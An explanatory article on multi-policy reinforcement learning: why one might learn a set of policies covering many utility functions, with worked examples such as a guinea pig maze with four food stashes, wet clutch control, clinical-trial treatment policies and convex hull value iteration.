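# Multi-policy reinforcement learning: learning a set of policies that covers many utility functions

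## Why learn many policies instead of one

Multi-policy reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks with several conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use. Its methods train a set of behaviours, and someone picks one after training, when it is clearer how much each objective matters. In most reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the trade-off before training and gets one behaviour that suits it.

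Reinforcement learning itself is learning by trial and error. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, explains it with a traffic signal at a busy junction. The signal is the agent, the thing that acts. At each step it observes a state (the queues in every lane, say) and takes an action, such as holding the green light a little longer. The traffic moves on, partly by chance, into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, or with what probability to take it. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

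$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, and it consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. With one reward function, each policy has a single value, and the better of two policies is the one with the higher value. There is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

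### From one reward to a vector

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes a single part of this. The reward function now gives a reward vector, a list with one reward per objective, and so the return becomes a vector too. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) separates the return vector, which varies from run to run, from its average, the value vector of the policy:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \big]$$

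Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs that follow it, and the bold letters are vectors. When values are vectors, policies can't always be ranked from best to worst. Röpke compares two settings of the traffic signal. One delays each vehicle by ten minutes and scores 9 out of 10 for safety; the other delays it by eight minutes and scores 7. If delay is counted as negative, the outcomes are (−10, 9) and (−8, 7), and neither is better on both objectives.

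A utility function turns a vector into one number that expresses how much a given user likes it. The simplest kind is linear. It gives each objective a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, and the utility is the weighted sum. With weights of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, the two settings score 3.3 and 2.5, so the user prefers the safer one. With the weights swapped, the scores are −4.3 and −3.5, so the user prefers the faster one. The preference switches at equal weights. A traffic department that doesn't yet know its weights, and has only these two settings to choose from, should keep both.

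That is the idea of a coverage set. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it by a condition that one can write, for a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and the set $\Pi$ of all allowed policies, as

$$\forall u \in \mathcal{U} \;\; \exists \pi \in CS \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi : \; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})$$

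Whichever utility function in the class the user turns out to have, the set contains a policy at least as good for that user as any other. The definition also requires every policy in the set to be best for at least one utility function. If two policies tie for best, the set needs only one of them. The required size of the set depends on the class. Linear utilities require a convex coverage set, while the Pareto front covers a much wider class. The Pareto front consists of the value vectors that no other policy can improve in one objective without doing worse in another.

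### Tuning one reward until it looks right

Engineers usually combine all their objectives into one reward by hand. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a water reservoir. The designer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for electricity and a smaller penalty for every step with too little water for irrigation. The designer then trains the agent, watches what it does, changes the numbers and trains again until the behaviour looks acceptable. *LEMUR* (2026) points out that standard training of AI systems from human feedback still compresses people's comparisons into a single reward, which can mix up quite different criteria.

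Hayes and colleagues raise five objections, the first of which is that the designer searches partly blind. Each round of tuning tries one way of combining the objectives, and the designer stops at an acceptable result without seeing what the untried combinations would have produced. The resulting policy may be fine, but it may also be arbitrarily far from the best one available, and the procedure gives the designer no way to tell.

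Tuning also lets the engineer who sets the penalties decide how much flood risk a region should accept in exchange for electricity, which is a question for its government. Worse, the engineer has to guess, because the effect of the weights on outcomes is hard to predict. Doubling the reward for power, for example, need not double the power produced. If people could see the candidate policies with their value vectors, they could choose between the outcomes they care about.

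Combining objectives into one value also makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and the owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has only a combined value, it can only report that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. If it has separate values, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot misjudged the danger to the dog or somebody gave the dog's safety too much weight.

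Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of the objectives. Standard algorithms rely on the return being additive, so that they can split it into the immediate reward and the value of everything after. A non-linear utility cannot be split this way. Suppose a user's utility is the product of two objectives, and a run gives rewards (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Ignoring discounting, the run totals (1, 1) and has utility 1, but each step on its own has utility 0, so adding the utilities of the steps gives 0. Such utilities occur in practice. Röpke cites studies of travellers whose trade-offs between time, cost and comfort no linear formula captures, and health economists also combine length and quality of life non-linearly.

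Finally, preferences can change after training. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on one handcrafted mix of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, someone has to redefine the reward and train the car again, whereas a car with a suitable set of policies can switch immediately to one that puts more weight on saving fuel.

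These objections call for different remedies. The robot with the vase needs separate value estimates, which a single policy can have. A non-linear utility that somebody can write down needs a different algorithm but still only one policy. The case for learning a set of policies rests on the other objections, which all arise because nobody knows the right trade-off at training time.

### The wet clutch, twice

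Hayes and colleagues make a concrete comparison using the wet clutch, which is found in tractors and other heavy vehicles and has friction plates that sit in oil. Van Moffaert, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues describe how it works in *Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*. An electric current opens a valve, the oil pressure rises, and a piston pushes the plates together until the motor drives the wheels. If the piston moves slowly, the clutch engages smoothly but takes a long time, while a fast piston causes a jerk and a large dip in torque, and may damage the clutch.

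An early report from the same research group shows how such a trade-off ends up inside one number. Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, gave their simulated clutch a single reward at the moment the piston touched the plates, which led to the return

$$R = \gamma^{t} \, \frac{c}{v + c}$$

where $t$ is the time of engagement, $v$ the speed of the piston and $c$ a constant, 0.001. The fraction favours a slow piston and $\gamma^t$ an early engagement, so the discount factor doubled as the dial between smoothness and speed. After preliminary tests with higher values the team settled on 0.5 as a good compromise. At that setting, one extra unit of time halves the return, and so does a piston speed of 0.001 instead of zero. It is hard to imagine a tractor driver stating a preference in those terms. The team repeated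 each experiment 25 times, and the runs ended with different control settings but similar speeds and engagement times. Repeating the training produced more or less the same trade-off 25 times over.

Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (2012) applied the approach to hardware in *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*. They learned a control signal in simulation, then trained it further on a real clutch with a different reward based on the measured torque loss. Hayes and colleagues describe the results as acceptable. A year later, in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods for the Engagement of a Wet Clutch*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) tried several formulas for combining the objectives, compared the trade-offs that each could reach, and used a simple search to explore the formulas' settings. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the policies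 they found were better than those of 2012, but don't say by how much. Van Vaerenbergh and Nowé worked on both studies, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the improvement. This is only one comparison on one machine, and it mainly supports the complaint about blind search.

Outer-loop methods run a single-objective learner once for each chosen preference or target, while inner-loop methods learn the whole set of policies in one run. Van Moffaert and colleagues argue for searching for the set directly, since repeated runs with different weights are not guaranteed to approximate it well. On a simulation of the clutch's first phase, their algorithm collected about 223 solutions on average, none of them beaten by another in the collection, compared with about 7 for random sampling.

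### When one policy is enough

Learning a set of policies takes more computation than learning one, so it needs a justification. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that should keep both commuting times and pollution low. Economists can convert both into money, but the price of pollution credits changes every day, and recomputing the plan for a complex network that often may be infeasible. The planners can instead compute a set once, in advance, that contains an optimal policy for every possible price, and then use the current price to choose one. In this case, they don't know the utility function during training but know it exactly when they choose a policy.

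Sometimes nobody writes down a utility function. A new train line, for example, might improve a transport system but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may belong to a committee whose members disagree. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that one could put a price on the view, for instance through the fall in nearby house prices. But they argue that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, which is why decision analysts normally present the alternatives first. In this case, the decision makers choose directly from the set of learned policies.

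Hayes and colleagues add that the utility function may change while the system is in use. For example, governments plan military purchases ten or fifteen years ahead, and a new government may have new priorities. If the agent had only one policy, it would have to retrain after each change and would make poor decisions while it adapted. A set of policies learned in advance avoids this, though cancelled orders and new training for personnel still cost money. Users may also want to review their chosen policy before it runs and swap it for another. If they notice an objective that everyone missed, such as pollution near a school, the agent has to learn again.

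One policy is enough when the utility function is known and stable, even if it is non-linear. It is also enough when the agent can question the user during training and narrow down the preferences as it learns. Some tasks barely have a trade-off. Roijers and colleagues mention a trading agent whose reward is the money it gains or loses. Learning a set of policies also requires someone to supply a separate reward for every objective, and *LEMUR* observes that most of the literature takes those rewards as given.

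### Can one reward express any goal?

Some researchers think multi-objective methods are unnecessary. According to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), which Vamplew and colleagues answer, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took a related position. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases, among which they counted multi-objective learning. As Roijers and colleagues reconstruct it, the claim is that one can always convert a task with several objectives into a single-objective task by choosing a function that combines the objectives and then defining a single additive reward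 that reproduces it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. If a goal is a particular behaviour, the hypothesis holds. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any deterministic policy is optimal if the agent gets a reward of +1 for taking the policy's action in each state and −1 for taking any other. But whoever writes that reward must already have the policy, so there is little left to learn.

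If a goal is a preference among outcomes, the reward hypothesis holds only under conditions that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out to specify in full. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises these conditions as five axioms, four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical conditions for describing choices under risk by an expected utility. The five axioms exclude people who find some outcomes impossible to compare, and anyone who ranks objectives so strictly that, for example, no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of safety. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward based on the agent's latest step.

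*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives a more concrete exception: an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk below a limit. The best policy may be to choose at random, foraging half the time. Under any scalar reward, some deterministic policy does at least as well, so no scalar reward can make the random policy the only best one. But the paper concedes that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their weights depend on the circumstances, the state can include them.

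That concession seems right. If utilities are linear, each user's preference corresponds to a scalar reward, and Sutton is right about each user taken alone. But training starts before anyone knows which user the agent will serve. A designer can put the weights into the state and train one agent across many weightings, but that agent then has a policy for each weighting, which is what advocates of multi-policy learning want. Training it also requires the separate rewards. Vamplew and colleagues stress that turning a vector of rewards into a single number loses information, and that an agent that has only received the combined number has no basis for adapting when the combination changes.

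## Which policies the set must contain: a maze with four food stashes

A designer who keeps the rewards separate still has to work out which policies are worth learning. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) approaches this question with the example of a guinea pig in a maze. The guinea pig knows the maze and can run to any one of four food stashes. The experimenter returns it to its cage after it eats, so it gets one meal per run. Stash 1 holds only hay, stash 2 only carrot, and stashes 3 and 4 some of each. Running to a particular stash is a policy, and its value vector is the contents of that stash, written as (hay, carrot).

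The experimenter's guinea pigs have different tastes. Chester likes only hay, Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally. If their utilities are linear, each stash is worth this much to each animal:

| Stash | Value vector | Chester, weights (1, 0) | Louis, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Milo, weights (0, 1) | Best when the hay weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | above 0.6 |
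| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 | never |

The last column takes a little algebra. Call the weight on hay $w$, so that carrot has weight $1-w$. Stashes 1 to 4 then score, in order,

$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.6, \qquad 0.7w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.3w$$

Stash 3 scores 0.6 whatever the weights, so stash 1 beats it when $w$ is above 0.6, and stash 2 beats it when $w$ is below 0.4. Stash 4 beats stash 3 only if $w$ is above 2/3, and stash 1 only if $w$ is below 4/7, or about 0.57. No weight meets both conditions. Stash 4 comes closest to the best score at $w = 0.6$, where it scores 0.58 against 0.6.

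The policies that lead to stashes 1, 2 and 3 therefore form a convex coverage set, the kind of set that linear utilities require. These three policies are enough for infinitely many possible guinea pigs. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration algorithm computes such sets for larger tasks.

The convex hull differs slightly from the convex coverage set, though many papers use the terms interchangeably. Roijers and colleagues define the convex hull as all the policies that are best for some weights, including those that only ever tie for best. For example, a fifth stash with (0.8, 0.3) would be exactly halfway between stashes 3 and 1. At $w = 0.6$ all three would score 0.6, so the new stash would belong to the convex hull, but a coverage set could leave it out without making any animal worse off.

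### The stash that no weighting selects

Barrett and Narayanan write that some other location "dominates" stash 4 whatever the weights. They mean that some stash always has a higher weighted sum, though it is a different stash for Milo than for Chester. Pareto dominance is a stricter relation, which doesn't involve weights at all. One value vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one:

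$$\mathbf{V} \succ_P \mathbf{V}' \iff \big(\forall i:\ V_i \ge V'_i\big) \ \text{and} \ \big(\exists i:\ V_i > V'_i\big)$$

Stash 4 has more carrot than stash 1 and more hay than stashes 2 and 3, so no other stash dominates it. This makes it Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front consists of all four vectors. A stash with (0.5, 0.4) would not be on the front, because stash 3 has more of both foods.

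If we plot hay on one axis and carrot on the other, the straight line from stash 3 to stash 1 passes through 0.45 carrot at 0.7 hay. Stash 4 has 0.7 hay but only 0.4 carrot, so it lies below the line, in a dent in the front. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum on the outer edge, so maximizing one never selects a point inside a dent.

But would any animal want stash 4? The paper stops at weighted sums, but its four vectors are enough to construct a case. Suppose a guinea pig needs 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot, and whichever food is scarcer relative to that need limits how well it does:

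$$u = \min\left(\frac{\text{hay}}{0.7},\ \frac{\text{carrot}}{0.4}\right)$$

Stash 4 scores 1, stash 3 scores 0.857 because it is short of hay, and stashes 1 and 2 score 0. The animal therefore prefers stash 4, which the convex coverage set leaves out. Roijers and colleagues describe the same situation in mining. One site yields the first mineral, another yields the second, and a third yields smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no prices would make it the most profitable.

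This utility function is increasing, which means that more of either food never makes the animal worse off. If we know only that the user's utility function is increasing, and the agent has to commit to one stash, then the set needs the whole Pareto front, because any point on it could be some user's favourite. For any point on a front with positive values, the recipe above gives a utility function that favours that point. It divides each objective by the point's own value and takes the smallest result as the utility. The chosen point scores 1, and every other point on the front scores less because it is lower in at least one objective.

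### Mixing two stashes

Now let the experimenter toss a weighted coin before each run, sending the animal to stash 1 with probability 0.3 and to stash 3 with probability 0.7. This is a mixture policy, and its value vector is the average of its ingredients:

$$0.3 \times (1, 0) + 0.7 \times (0.6, 0.6) = (0.72,\ 0.42)$$

On average, the animal gets more hay and more carrot than stash 4 offers. For the guinea pig that needs both foods, the average meal has a utility of about 1.03, compared with 1 for stash 4. Any probability of stash 1 between a quarter and a third gives at least as much of both foods as stash 4.

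The choice of which policies to mix matters more. Roijers and colleagues warn against mixing policies that aren't neighbours on the outer edge. For example, mixing stashes 1 and 2 in proportions of 70 to 30 gives (0.7, 0.3), which is worse than stash 4.

The trick works in general, and Roijers and colleagues prove it by contradiction. Joining the neighbouring members of a convex coverage set forms a surface, and mixtures can reach every point on it, so for any policy below the surface some mixture is at least as good in every objective. A policy above the surface would have a higher weighted sum than every member of the set for some weights. But once the weights are fixed, the task has a single objective, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The coverage set already contains such a policy for every choice of weights, so no policy can lie above the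 surface. Therefore, for any increasing utility function applied to average outcomes, some mixture from the convex coverage set is as good as any policy. As a consequence, the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same over the set of all stochastic policies, as Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) state in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search*.

An agent in the maze therefore needs to store only three policies and a way to choose among them at random. Pareto optimality is the usual goal in the field, so Roijers and colleagues call it surprising that a method that learns several policies needs the full Pareto front only when the utility function may be non-linear and the designer forbids random choice.

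There are good reasons to forbid randomization in some tasks. Roijers and colleagues consider it inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by coin toss. Hayes and colleagues mention a dam whose controller might, with some probability, open the gates and drain the whole reservoir onto a town, a harm that good average performance would not make up for.

An agent can sometimes alternate between actions instead of choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from 1982 with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. An agent that always takes the same action has three possible policies, all of them Pareto-optimal. But an agent that alternates between the first two actions does better in both objectives than one that always takes the third, provided the discount factor is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating earns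 about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10). So when a designer forbids random choice and the utility may be non-linear, the search has to include policies that depend on the time as well as the state, which makes the set larger and harder to compute.

### One meal or the average of many

The score of 1.03 applies to an animal whose diet only has to balance over many runs. If every meal has to be balanced on its own, the animal finds only hay with probability 0.3, for a utility of 0, and eats at stash 3 with probability 0.7, for a utility of 0.857. The mixture's expected utility is then 0.6, well below the guaranteed 1 at stash 4.

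There are thus two ways to apply a utility function to a policy with uncertain outcomes. Writing $\mathbf{R}$ for the return vector of one run, they are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

The left expression is the utility of the expected returns, called scalarised expected returns (SER). The right expression is the expected utility of the returns, called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two are equal for linear utilities, because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*), so Chester, Milo and Louis can ignore the distinction.

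For non-linear utilities, the right criterion depends on how the user experiences the outcomes. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a power plant with a pollution limit. If the limit applies to the whole year, clean days can make up for dirty ones, and the plant should maximise the utility of its average outcome. If the city fines the plant for each day above the limit, every day counts separately.

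Under the expected utility of returns, a mixture of policies can never score higher than the best policy in it, because its score is an average of theirs. The proof that a convex coverage set is enough therefore no longer applies, and the set must include the policy that goes to stash 4 for a guinea pig that needs a balanced meal every time.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a cook with a similar problem. The cook has limited time before a feast to catch fish in a river and collect wood in a forest, and needs two units of wood to grill each fish. If the cook tosses a coin and spends the whole afternoon on either fish or wood, the average result includes some of each and looks satisfactory, but the cook never has both on the same afternoon and so can't grill any fish.

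Variation between runs can raise or lower expected utility, depending on the shape of the utility function. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues compare two lotteries for someone whose utility is the sum of the squares of two objectives. The first pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second pays (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. If one averages the outcomes before applying the utility function, the first lottery scores higher, with 18 against 12.02. If one applies the function to each outcome before averaging, the second scores higher, with 19.4 against 19, because squaring makes the rare 10 very valuable.

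The Pareto front can fail under this criterion. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe a patient choosing between two treatments, scored on effectiveness and comfort. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). The average of A is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B, so a method that looks for the Pareto front discards B. But if the patient wants a balance and their utility is the product of the two scores, A always gives a utility of 0, while B gives 0.2025. The patient will probably go through the treatment only once, so A's higher average is of little use to them.

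Röpke and colleagues propose a larger set that compares whole distributions of outcomes. Roughly, one policy removes another only if, for every outcome vector, it is no more likely than the other to end up at or below that vector in all objectives at once. It must also have a strictly better distribution in at least one individual objective. This set always includes the Pareto front, and it keeps treatment B.

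Their guarantee is narrower than the example suggests. They prove, for two objectives, that the set contains the best policies for people who are risk-averse in a particular sense. These people prefer an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) to an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), since the second gamble includes the worst possible outcome. The patient with the product utility has the opposite preference, because the first gamble always gives 0 and the second gives 0.5 on average. The set does contain treatment B, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it contains the best treatment for every patient with this preference.

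### How to score a set

Learning algorithms usually find only an approximate set, so researchers need a way to compare one set with another. Suppose one algorithm finds stashes 3 and 4 and another finds stashes 1, 2 and 3. The common measures disagree about which did better:

| Set found | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−0.1, −0.1) | Expected utility, all weights equally likely | Largest utility loss, linear utilities |
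|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stashes 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.617 | 0.4 |
| Stashes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0 |

Hypervolume is the volume of outcomes, above a fixed reference point, that the set matches or beats. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), it is the area between the points and the axes. Stash 3 covers a 0.6 by 0.6 square with an area of 0.36, and stash 4 adds a strip 0.1 wide and 0.4 high, for a total of 0.40. Stashes 1 and 2 add nothing, because each lies on an axis and its rectangle has no area.

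Expected utility asks how well the users do if each gets the best policy in the set $S$ for their own preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big]$$

If every hay weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a fifth of the animals offered stashes 1, 2 and 3 choose stash 3 and get a utility of 0.6. The rest choose stash 1 or 2 and get between 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 on average. The average over all the animals is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76. With only stashes 3 and 4, two thirds of the animals get 0.6 and the remaining third get 0.65 on average, so the overall average is 0.617. The set with stashes 3 and 4 has the larger hypervolume, even though its average utility is lower.

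The reference point is part of the problem. Moving it to (−0.1, −0.1) gives the rectangles of stashes 1 and 2 some area and reverses the ranking. Hayes and colleagues note that researchers may choose the point arbitrarily. They also object that hypervolume corresponds to nothing a user cares about. A new policy at the far end of the range can increase it a lot even if nobody wants that policy, while a useful policy close to the existing ones barely changes it. They consider the measure inapplicable to linear utilities, since it rewards points in dents. In the maze, adding stash 4 to stashes 1, 2 and 3 raises the hypervolume from 0.36 to 0.40 without raising the maximum of any weighted sum.

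Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed expected utility as a measure, along with the largest utility loss. The latter looks for the user whom the set serves worst, compared with the true best set $S^*$:

$$\max_{u}\Big(\max_{\pi \in S^*} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - \max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big)$$

With stashes 3 and 4, the worst-served animal is Milo, who gets 0.6 instead of 1. In practice nobody knows the true best set for a hard task, so Hayes and colleagues suggest using a good reference set instead, such as everything the compared algorithms found.

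These measures are easier to interpret than hypervolume, but they depend on assumptions about the users. If every animal had a hay weight between 0.4 and 0.6, both sets would score 0.6. If every animal needed 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot at each meal, the set with stash 4 would score 1 and the other 0.857. Someone who reports an expected utility should say which users it averages over.

All of these scores also depend on correct value vectors, but a learning agent has only estimates. If an agent overestimated the carrot in stash 4 as 0.46, the stash would rise above the line between stashes 3 and 1, and some animals would go there by mistake. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend testing the learned policies thoroughly in separate runs before anyone chooses between them.

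### Starting from the user

Much of the early literature took the Pareto front as the goal by definition. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and contrast it with a utility-based one, in which the designer derives the set from what is known about the users. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) made the same case to the reinforcement learning community. In the version that Hayes and colleagues recommend, the designer first collects all available information about the users' utility and decides which kinds of policy to allow. Together, these determine the set. The designer then chooses an algorithm and, if the set has several policies, a way for users to pick one.

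In the maze, different answers lead to quite different sets:

| What the experimenter knows about the animals | Random choice | Policies to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, any weights | Allowed or not | Stashes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Linear utility, hay matters at least as much as carrot | Allowed or not | Stashes 1 and 3 |
| Any increasing utility of the average meal | Allowed | Stashes 1, 2 and 3, plus a coin |
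| Any increasing utility of the average meal | Forbidden | All four stashes |
| Any increasing utility of each single meal | Allowed or not | All four stashes |

Other kinds of knowledge can shrink the set further. Suppose the two numbers were the meals of two cage-mates, and the experimenter wanted to be fair to both. Under one common fairness condition, if two outcomes have the same total, the one with the smaller gap is better. Hayes and colleagues describe a test for this condition that compares first the worse-off party's share and then the running totals. Stash 3 gives the worse-off animal 0.6 and the pair 1.2, both the highest in the maze, so going there would be the only policy worth learning.

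Hayes and colleagues object to the axiomatic approach mainly because the Pareto front is often very large, so an algorithm may use most of its computation on policies that no user would choose. Domain knowledge can often prevent this. For instance, if the objectives are quantities of goods that a company buys and sells on an open market, the company's utility is the sum of price times quantity, which is linear.

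The axiomatic approach does require less of the designer, and a wrong assumption about the users can hurt them. An experimenter who wrongly assumed that all guinea pigs have linear utilities would never learn the route to stash 4. An animal that needed both foods at every meal would then have to settle for stash 3 and lose a seventh of its utility. But seeking the Pareto front also assumes that utility is increasing and that it applies to averages. Röpke and colleagues' patient violates the second assumption and so loses treatment B.

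## Treatment policies from clinical trials

For many chronic illnesses, the drugs that control symptoms best also tend to have worse side effects, and patients differ in how they weigh the two. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) presents a method for learning treatment policies from trial data without settling this trade-off in advance. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extends the method.

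These trials have several stages, and at each one researchers randomly assign every patient a treatment, then record symptoms, side effects and other measurements. In reinforcement learning terms, the patient's condition is the state, the treatment is the action, and each patient's record is one run of a random policy. An algorithm can use many such records to estimate a better policy, which chooses the next treatment based on how the patient has responded so far.

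The data don't determine which reward the analyst should use. A policy that minimises symptoms will choose aggressive drugs, while one that minimises side effects will choose milder, less effective ones. The analyst works with the data once, long before future patients and their doctors choose a treatment. A doctor could ask each patient for exact weights and rerun the analysis, but Lizotte and colleagues point out that eliciting weights is slow and unreliable. A single recommendation also doesn't show how close the decision was. Lizotte and colleagues therefore identify the preferences that would make each treatment the best choice. Patients who see that their preferences lie near the boundary between two treatments can then choose based on cost or dosing schedule.

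### Backing up a set instead of a maximum

The method builds on convex hull value iteration, the algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan illustrated with the guinea pig's maze. Ordinary value iteration works on tasks with one reward. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for the next state $s'$:

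$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big]$$

Each update carries the value of the best next action one step back in time. With a reward vector there is often no single best next action, so convex hull value iteration keeps a set of vectors $\mathring{Q}(s,a)$ for each state and action. It carries back every vector that is best for some weights:

$$\mathring{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \operatorname{hull} \bigcup_{a'} \mathring{Q}(s',a') \Big]$$

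One update takes five operations on sets:

1. Union: for each possible next state, collect the vectors of all its actions.
2. Prune: drop the vectors that no weights make best. This is the "hull" in the formula.
3. Scale: multiply the remaining vectors by the discount factor and by the probability of reaching that state.
4. Sum: add each vector from one next state to each vector from the others, and prune again.
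5. Shift: add the immediate reward vector to every result.

The sum is the least obvious step. The agent can't control which state it lands in, but it can plan a different continuation for each. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The first state offers continuations worth (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.7), and the second offers (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8). The six possible plans have average values of (0.75, 0.35), (0.7, 0.5), (0.6, 0.55), (0.55, 0.7), (0.45, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.75). Pruning removes the third and the fifth. The third plan, for example, combines the compromise (0.5, 0.6) in the first state with (0.7, 0.5), which favours the first objective, in the second, and no single set of weights makes both choices optimal.

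The correctness proof fixes any weights $\mathbf{w}$ and considers only the best weighted score in each set, $\max_{\mathbf{q} \in \mathring{Q}(s,a)} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{q}$. Pruning leaves this score unchanged because it removes only vectors that are never the best. The best score in a union is the highest of the best scores in its parts. Scaling and shifting change all the scores in the same way. The best score of a sum is the sum of the best scores, because the agent can choose its continuation in each next state independently. Together, these facts reduce the set recurrence to the ordinary one with the reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. For every choice of weights, the algorithm therefore produces the same values as ordinary value iteration and needs no more iterations to converge.

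Each iteration is more expensive, however. If every set holds $n$ vectors and there are $d$ objectives, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that the straightforward version multiplies the cost of ordinary learning by up to

$$O\big(n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}\big)$$

With four objectives and 20 vectors per set, this factor is on the order of 160,000. The sets can also become very large. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is best for some weights, and a task with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies. Barrett and Narayanan suggest using few objectives, perhaps five at most, and ruling out weights that no user would have. They also suggest storing the reason for keeping or dropping each vector, so that the next iteration can check whether the old reasons still hold. This takes less computation than computing the hull again.

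They tested the algorithm on a resource-gathering task like those in strategy games. An agent leaves its home base on a grid, picks up one or both of two resources and carries them back. Two squares contain enemies. Each time the agent steps on one, it has a 10% chance of being attacked, which costs a penalty of 1, sends it home and makes it lose whatever it was carrying. The reward vector has one entry for attacks and one for each resource, and the discount factor is 0.9, so longer detours reduce the value of what the agent brings home. The algorithm found six policies that are best for some non-negative weights:

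| Policy | Resources collected | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second only | Avoids both enemies |
| 2 | Both | Crosses both enemy squares |
| 3 | First only | Crosses the first enemy square in both directions |
| 4 | Both | Avoids the first enemy, crosses the second |
| 5 | First only | Avoids both enemies |
| 6 | First only | Crosses the first enemy square once |

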